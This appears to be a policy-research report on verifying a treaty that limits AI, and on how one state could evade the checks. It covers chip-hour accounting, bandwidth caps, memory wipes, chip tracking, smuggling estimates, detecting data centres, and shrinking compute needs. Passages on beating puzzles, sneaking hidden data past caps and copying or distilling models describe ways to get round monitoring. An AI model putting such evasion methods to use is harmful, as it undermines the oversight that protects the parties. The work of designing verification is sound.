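If South assumes 40% and North secretly achieves 50%, North has 160,000 chip-hours to spare, equivalent to 222 chips running all month, while South's calculation shows only 20,000. If South assumes 50% and an honest North manages only 40%, South will think 160,000 chip-hours are missing.

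Baker and colleagues propose that South assume a high but achievable efficiency, and help North reach it if necessary. South might dislike giving engineering advice to a rival, but Baker and colleagues expect the gains to be limited.

South could also compare each chip's pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. This fails if North can do that work in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how feasible that is. Cankaya points out that replay can reveal the batch sizes and how North divided the model among its chips, so South could simulate how busy those chips should have been.

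### Filling the spare hours

South could use up the spare capacity with the hash puzzles described earlier, instead of estimating how much there is. If patrol work takes 60% of the data centre's capacity, South sends enough puzzles to occupy the other 40%.

However, if North can solve the puzzles twice as fast as South expects, they take up only 20% of its capacity. North can use the 20% this frees for something else and hand in the answers at the expected pace. North might be faster than expected because it has better software, or because it deliberately ran slowly when South measured its speed. The puzzles also waste a lot of electricity.

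### Limiting what the machines can exchange

A limit on communication doesn't require South to know how fast the chips are. When many machines train one model, each uses its own share of the data to calculate corrections to the weights, and the machines normally combine these corrections before the next step. Machines that only run a finished model can mostly work separately.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would require each group of chips to exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second with the others. It estimates that a group of 72 chips that only runs the model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for its text.

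A data transfer cap of 10 megabytes a second would leave plenty of room for text. For a model with one trillion weights, an update at one byte per weight is a terabyte, which would take almost 28 hours to send. Ten thousand such updates would take more than 30 years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two AI chips each. Training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, and text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, and video generation needed less because each clip took so long to compute. Text, image and video generation would therefore fit under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, while training would far exceed it. Loading a model onto the chips would also exceed the cap, so an agreement would need a separate rule for that.

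Some training methods need much less communication because copies of a model train separately and combine what they have learned only occasionally. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one such method, DiLoCo, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They report that the cap withstood this attempt, but they consider further progress in such methods the main threat to the approach. A test with four chips is also weak evidence about a data centre with thousands.

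Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes two further restrictions. North would divide its chips into "pods" just big enough to run the largest approved model, and a router would send each request to a random pod, which would make it hard to train a model across several pods. With a cap of 125 megabytes a second per pod, the company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. A single pod would have about a sixtieth of the fast memory needed.

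These are a vendor's estimates, generated with an AI research tool, for a design that nobody has yet built or attacked. Raising the cap tenfold would cut the penalty from 350 to 35. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for smaller models and entirely new training methods.

The pods would make normal service less convenient. A model could no longer search the web or run code from inside its pod, so software outside would have to do this and send back the results as a new request. North would also have to fine-tune its models elsewhere. These are minor drawbacks for a patrol model that reads reports and writes orders.

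However, the cap does little against brief fine-tuning. A job that fits on one machine needs no communication with the others, and a few dozen examples can be enough to alter a model's behaviour.

### Erasing what the machines remember

A memory wipe removes anything North has stored on its machines, such as a half-trained model. South can't trust North's machines to report that they have deleted everything, so it makes them fill their memory with values it can check, which leaves no space for anything else.

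South begins by sending a short random number. The machine uses it to calculate a value for every location in its memory, and South then asks for the contents of locations chosen at random. North might try to keep a hidden model and calculate each value only when South asks for it. To prevent this, each value depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)).

Here, L(n) is the value for location n, H is a hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are earlier points in the calculation. A machine that has deleted a value must redo a long chain of calculations to get it back, and will miss the deadline for answering.

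Amodo Design, which builds prototype verification equipment, reports a first test of this method on Nvidia H200 hardware in *Memory Wipes*. It assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. Recovering a discarded value would take at least 65,536. To cheat, North would therefore have to calculate hashes about 1.6 times faster than South thought it could, so the objection to puzzles applies here too. South could demand longer chains, but they would slow the wipe.

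Amodo Design scaled up its results to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. This corrects an earlier estimate that left out part of the security requirement. Disks take much longer. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about 1 hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take more than a day.

To speed this up, Amodo Design plans to study writing to several disks at once, wiping only part of each system, and keeping disks outside the trays. If the disks were kept outside, the 43-minute estimate would apply to the trays, but South would still have to control what the disks could send back.

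The machines also have to be wiped at the same time, or North could move its data from one to another. Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, because some software has to keep running. A gibibyte is tiny for a data centre, but it could hold a model with about two billion weights at 4 bits each. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

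After a wipe, North has to reload the patrol model and could try to load something else with it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis written for researchers in the field, suggests a fast channel that accepts only approved weights, with a strict cap on all other data. The cap and the time between wipes then determine how much hidden data North could bring in:

| Time between wipes | Cap of 10 megabytes a second | Cap of 100 kilobytes a second |
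|---|---|---|
| One day | 864 gigabytes | 8.6 gigabytes |
| One hour | 36 gigabytes | 360 megabytes |
| Five minutes | 3 gigabytes | 30 megabytes |

At the looser cap with hourly wipes, North could load a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B, but loading would finish only about two minutes before the next wipe. Hourly wipes are impractical, though, if each takes 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up only 3% of the machine's time, so South would do better to combine daily wipes with a very low cap. A cap of one kilobyte a second would easily accommodate a few hundred short reports a day and would let in at most 86 megabytes between wipes.

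### Work that fits into small compartments

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes checking a property that ordinary inference has and large training runs lack. North first commits to a fixed program, including the model's weights. Its work is compartmentalised if North can divide all the data entering and leaving its machines into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet these conditions:

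- Each input and each output is smaller than an agreed size.
- The fixed program turns each input into its output with no more than an agreed amount of computing.

A finished model's answer depends only on the fixed program and the request. Even a million-token request takes up only about 2 megabytes. If the patrol model needs to know about last week's events, North can include them in the request.

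Each training step depends on weights that the previous steps have changed, and those weights are not part of the fixed program. To reproduce a late step, North would have to supply either all the earlier training data or the current training state. A trillion tokens of data take up about 2 terabytes, a million times as much as the long request. The training state of a model with one trillion weights is even larger, at 8 to 16 terabytes, assuming 8 to 16 bytes per weight as Lucid Computing does.

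The ICML paper argues that a data centre carrying out a frontier training run could not pass the paper's checks, even if it used an algorithm designed to fool them. The checks would not require North to reveal confidential information. But the argument concerns very large runs. A thousand training examples of 500 tokens each take up only a megabyte, so a small fine-tuning job might fit within limits that allow for long requests.

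### Training disguised as ordinary use

Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem for limits on communication. Much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which is a form of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that a state with some undeclared chips could run this part in its declared data centres and the rest in secret. The results would have to get past South's checks, but an imprecise replay could let hidden data through.

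The analysis concludes that any one of three stricter measures would probably make this impractical with current algorithms. South could account for more than 95% of the computing or memory, wipe the machines every few minutes, or reduce the room for hidden data to less than 0.01% of the traffic. No known prototype had met any of these standards when the analysis first appeared. A later note gave a more optimistic assessment, particularly of memory accounting and replay. The 95% standard is still hard to meet because, in the example above, an error of ten percentage points in utilisation left 22% of the chip-hours unexplained.

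### A second model that needs no training

North may not need to train anything in the declared data centre. It could bring in a trained model, perhaps one that anyone can download, and run it there.

| Method | What it can rule out | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Hidden work above the margin of error | Any model that fits within the margin |
| Puzzles | Hidden work, if South knows North's speed | Work in time saved by faster solving |
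| Bandwidth cap | Efficient training across many machines | A finished model, or fine-tuning on one machine |
| Memory wipes | Data kept through the wipe | Anything loaded afterwards |
| Compartmentalisation | Very large training runs | A finished model, and perhaps brief fine-tuning |

South therefore also needs the network taps and replay described earlier, with their list of approved weights. If the second model sends a plan through the monitored cables, replay with the approved weights will fail to reproduce that message.

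The second model might instead send its plan by a route the taps miss, such as a radio signal. Even a leak of one kilobit a second could carry a 1,000-character order in eight seconds. Compute accounting and wipes help here because they restrict the hidden work itself, whatever route its results take.

Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. North could ask an unaltered copy of the patrol model to plan the cyberattack. The hash would match and the replay would succeed, so the checking software would also have to examine what the request was about.

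Two rivals could make this easier by giving the patrol model its own small site, with only the chips it needs and no other permitted work. South could then set a very low cap, wipe the machines daily and replay every order. South would still need to check North's other declared data centres, but it could concentrate its strictest checks on a few racks.

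## Could a rival system be built on hidden chips?

Checks at the patrol site, however strict, cover only chips that North has declared. If North also keeps chips in a tunnel, it can run a second model there with no tap on the cables and no puzzles to solve.

South can look for hidden chips by tracking each chip from the factory or by searching for the buildings that house them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how tracking narrows the search. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, South has to search only for the chips that already existed when the agreement began.

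Researchers measure hidden capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip as it is made, then follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect nobody will be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing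 hardware one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because governments can control its movement.

A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent for monitoring a factory. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, checking what came out. Missiles are easier to count than chips, though, because chips are small enough to smuggle out in a suitcase.

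A register would also have to track chips after they leave the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules in the *AI 2040* plan, which proposes an agreement between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

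The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

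Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although its researchers were not trying to find smaller sites.

Even a very good register could leave many chips undeclared. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing capacity. If 1% of 20.2 million chips went undeclared, that would be 202,000 chips. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regards eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

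### How many chips have already gone astray

Since 2022, American export controls have barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which has tested chip tracking in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

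Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI lowered the chip total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For example, if 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators had found a quarter of the smuggled chips, the true total would be 520,000.

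For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). It then added a share for buyers who arranged their own imports.

| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

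The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI had no data on how much chip smuggling comes to light, so it put the share at roughly a quarter, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resale estimate also uses part of an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. That model gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone (CNAS, 2025). Because of this overlap, the similarity between Epoch AI's and CNAS's results is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

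More recent work has documented further cases but has not produced a new estimate of the total. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. These amounts are far smaller than those in the Supermicro case, which suggests that trade and procurement records reveal only a small part of the illicit trade.

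Smuggled chips may not be secret. Reselling them is legal in China, and dealers advertise them, so China could declare them if it joined an agreement. The estimates matter to a treaty mainly because they show how inaccurate official sales records can be. If North secretly held 660,000 H100-equivalents when it signed, it could fill 66 sites with 10,000 each, and even perfect tracking of new chips would not reveal the ones it already had.

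### What a data centre looks like from outside

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and much of its cooling equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that a large site's chillers are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity by combining satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements aren't reliable enough on their own.

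Smaller sites are much harder to recognise, as Koopmanschap and Barten show:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

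A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A group of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady load of 10 megawatts doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts.

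Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. The figure comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can show that detection is possible at this size but can't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may well do better than a researcher with public images.

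A state that wanted to deceive its rival could try to hide the site by building underground or by generating its own electricity, so that no power company had a record of the load. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Seismic sensors can detect vibration from underground cooling machinery, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepting communications may not help much, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building.

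Developers can also spread training over many small sites, at some cost in efficiency.

However, North could run a finished model on far fewer chips. The 72 that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed for DeepSeek-R1 would fit in the container if they were H100s. Searching for buildings can therefore make it harder for North to develop a powerful new model in secret, but it can't show that North isn't running a second model somewhere. Requirements are also falling, so the search will get harder each year.

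### What a state could set aside before signing

A government that expects an agreement has a reason to hide chips before the counting starts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, estimates in a supplement on covert projects that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The forecasters see an 80% chance that the true figure falls within that range.

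In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The hidden share would then be between 200,000 and 2.8 million, far more than Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could easily put in one place. One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000.

The forecasters still expect such a project to fail, mainly for lack of chips. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for legal AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project would have. The plan is meant to preserve this advantage by letting the number of legal chips grow and by slowing the discovery of better training methods, which a covert project could copy once they were published.

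A project member gave two further reasons in the discussion below Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). A covert project would be hard to keep secret, and monitoring would make it hard to use legal AI systems for its research. The project member put the chance that a covert project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected at around 10%, and the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then at around 50%.

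One critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* was less worried about covert projects, expecting both governments to be too afraid of AI to attempt one. The critic preferred a different plan, in which governments would destroy the factories and machines that make AI chips. Under that plan, the critic estimated, spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. The critic also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a hidden stock would shrink steadily once tracking had cut off replacements.

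Others replied that, despite the fear, each government would still be tempted to gain an advantage by building something slightly more powerful than the treaty allowed, and that governments can assemble more hidden chips and expertise than anyone else. Friedman objects that the two sides would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of computing capacity, along with the inspectors and the rules of evidence. If an initial declaration is wrong, precise tracking afterwards will not correct it.

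Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that members of the forecasting team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

The 10% estimate reassures South about only part of the problem, because it applies to a project that has to develop a better AI with few chips and little outside help. North already has capable models and could copy one onto hidden chips in an afternoon.

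### People, money and surprise visits

Some evidence doesn't depend on how large a building is. A hidden site needs engineers, guards and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

With 500 people, the chance that at least one comes forward is 92% a year. With 50 people, it is 22% a year, or 71% over five years. An agreement could make each person more likely to come forward by offering whistleblowers protection, money and a safe way to contact inspectors. It could also give inspectors the right to interview chip engineers in private about what they have been working on.

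Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Financial records can help find hidden chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 10,000 H100-equivalents cost roughly $180 million. A private company would struggle to hide a purchase of that size from auditors and banks. A state could hide it more easily in a secret military budget, but the seller and any foreign shipping company or bank would still have records. An agreement could require sellers to report large orders and let both sides compare the reports with the chip register.

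Inspectors also need to see the chips, because records can be false. Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2025 that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China. Inspections should therefore come with little warning, and inspectors should check something harder to copy than a label, such as a key inside the chip.

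South would need challenge inspections to check sites that North never declared. These would let it name any building and send inspectors at short notice. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but no government used it in the treaty's first 25 years. A wrong accusation embarrasses the accuser, and the accused may retaliate with demands of its own.

Challenge inspections work best when South knows roughly where to look. Suppose 300 buildings in North have the right size and power supply, one of them hides chips, and South may visit seven a year. If South chooses at random, it has a 2.3% chance of visiting the right one that year. If satellite images and an informant have narrowed the list to 20, the chance is 35%. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other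 side's cooperation. South could use such methods to choose its seven buildings.

### How much doubt governments have accepted

The history of nuclear inspections suggests that checks on declared sites are not enough. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for weapons in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site the inspectors visited. The world learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

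Governments responded by strengthening the system in 1997 with an additional agreement, under which countries can give inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, where the inspectors can take environmental samples. Sampling had already proved useful in North Korea in 1992, when traces of plutonium did not match the government's account of how much it had produced. North Korea then refused to open two suspicious sites, so the inspectors could establish that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing.

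Hidden chips are in one respect harder to find than hidden uranium, because enrichment plants release particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, while a chip leaves no such trace after someone moves it. But only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips, whereas uranium is found in many countries.

No inspection system has removed all doubt, so governments have had to decide how much to accept. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. The Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious tremors on site. They first asked for about twenty inspections a year and later came down to seven. The Soviet government, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, offered no more than three.

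Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained each year, but they could not say whether seven visits were enough and three too few. That depended on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how much the inspectors might learn about things other than testing. The two governments never agreed on a number. In August 1963, they and Britain instead signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

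Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, later proposed that verification is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. This standard allows militarily insignificant violations to go undetected.

By this standard, the number of hidden chips South can tolerate depends on what else the agreement permits. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little while both countries openly ran far larger and more capable systems, but could be decisive if everyone else had given up advanced AI. The critic disagreed, arguing that a secret model would have more to seize in a world full of chips and robots.

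South would also have to recognise a violation in time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it, whereas the evidence of dangerous AI development might be only the conflicting opinions of an expert panel. The essay also criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle such disputes before one side starts destroying the other's chips. South and North would need to agree in advance on what counts as grounds for suspicion and how quickly the accused must admit inspectors.

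If North's hidden model could do serious damage with a single rack of chips, no realistic search would meet Nitze's standard. South might then limit the agreement to what it can check, as the 1963 test ban did. That could include large training runs and the patrol system itself. South might also prepare its ports for an attack planned by a model it had failed to find.

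## How quickly does the compute needed for a hidden system shrink?

Any limit that South sets on hidden chips will go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. A stock of chips that is harmless when the treaty begins could be enough to train a dangerous model a few years later.

Algorithmic efficiency is measured by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it, one model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less. If the amount needed halves every h months, then after t months it is

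C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h),

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start and h is the halving time.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations today. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Over 180 days, one chip would then perform about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so North would need roughly 10,600 H100s. If the compute required halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years, and North would then need only about 1,300 H100s, whose cooling equipment could pass for a hospital's.

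Better chips perform more operations per second or per dollar. This is separate from the effect of better methods, which reduce the number of operations needed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year as it did the year before, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of about 1.3. If South and its partners tracked every new chip from the factory, North's hidden project would not get these gains, but it could still run better methods on its old chips.

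### How researchers estimate the halving time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual historical baseline. It uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of weights, the amount of text it was trained on and its release date. The date captures how much more developers got out of each weight and each token as their methods improved. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled both the effective number of weights and the effective amount of text every 16 months, effective computation would double every eight months.

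Their central estimate of the halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. After two years, North would need about 260 H100s if the halving time were 4.5 months, or about 3,300 if it were 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers, which have driven much of the progress since.

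Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, and assumed that

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b.

The slope k measures how much extra computation improves ability when the methods stay the same, and b rises as the methods improve. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k is hard to estimate. The Llama 2 family implies a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

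*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures the decline more directly by tracking the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. Between 2023 and 2025, this amount fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and by nearly 60 in a weighted average of levels. The yearly factor for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which a critic in the study's online discussion took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic first blamed two models that had used a lot of computation inefficiently, but removing both lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic still forecast a 13-fold fall at one level over the next year.

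Controlled experiments on small models give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations each. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better designs a factor of 3.7.

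Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is that, across all stages of training, the compute needed shrinks by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table applies each central estimate to the example.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Halving time | H100s needed after two years |
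|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 times | 18 months | 4,300 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 1,500 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 4.6 months | 290 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 110 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 months | 41 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 times | 2 months | 3 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand after only two years, partly because the studies measure different things. MIRI's figures include the benefit of learning from existing stronger models, while Patel and Han deliberately held most things fixed. A hidden project would want to use every advantage, so South should probably worry more about the lower half of the table. It should also review any limit on hidden chips at least once a year.

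### Gains that appear only at large scale

A hidden project might not get the full benefit of better methods, because some of them help large training runs much more than small ones. The 2024 baseline implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern components from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components changed the amount by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

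Two changes brought larger gains at larger scales. Developers replaced the older LSTM design with the transformer, which almost all language models now use, and they learned to balance a model's size against its amount of training data. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended such trends to the scale of 2023 and calculated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

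Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an apparently steady flow of discoveries may therefore be partly one old discovery whose efficiency gain increases as training runs grow. If so, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also lengthen the halving time.

This evidence is limited because the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test the effects of better data or reasoning. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

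North's runs would also be small only in relative terms. With 1,300 H100s, North could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 180 days, more than 600 times the amount that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. At that scale, it would already get most of the benefit of the transformer. North would have more trouble with future methods that work only in runs too large for it to perform, and it might overlook them because they could look unpromising in small experiments.

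### Shortcuts that avoid full training

North's easiest shortcut to a hidden model is to copy a declared one. The copy needs no training, so the halving time is irrelevant. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Asking North to delete the model afterwards would not help much, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and Barnett describes proving that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem.

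North could also fine-tune a model that anyone can download. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, come to 2.5 million tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 10¹⁸ operations, which would take one H100 44 minutes at 40% utilization, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory. Training on a billion tokens would take 64 chips less than five hours.

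Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, can add abilities that fine-tuning probably can't. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. If North made the same saving, it would need about 320 H100s instead of 10,600. It is very uncertain whether the saving would carry over, because DistilBERT was a small model from an earlier period. Distillation also needs a teacher that already has the ability, so it can help a project catch up with the best existing model but not, by itself, surpass it.

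Under a treaty, the declared model could be the teacher. If North's declared site handles only patrol reports, South might notice a stream of questions and answers that looks like training material. North could hide that stream much more easily in a commercial service with billions of requests a day.

### Running the system once it exists

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A few chips are enough for one model to plan one attack, but running thousands of copies in parallel, for instance on AI research, takes more.

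If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second (the rate in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of leaks) and each copy of the model uses 50, one chip can run 40 copies. A container with 72 chips could run 2,880 copies, and the 1,300 chips in the training example could run 52,000 after training. A real model might be several times slower, but a hidden stock of chips large enough to train a model could usually run a great many copies of it.

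The cost of running models is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. At that rate, North's old chips could do nine times as much work after two years. Reasoning models partly offset this gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, but reasoning models write many more tokens per task, which makes each answer considerably more expensive.

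### When a lead protects and when it doesn't

Better methods help open projects as well as hidden ones. Suppose an open project has R times as much training computation as a hidden one, and both use the same methods. The open project reaches each level of ability first. The hidden one, if its stock of chips stays the same, reaches that level after

delay = h × log₂(R).

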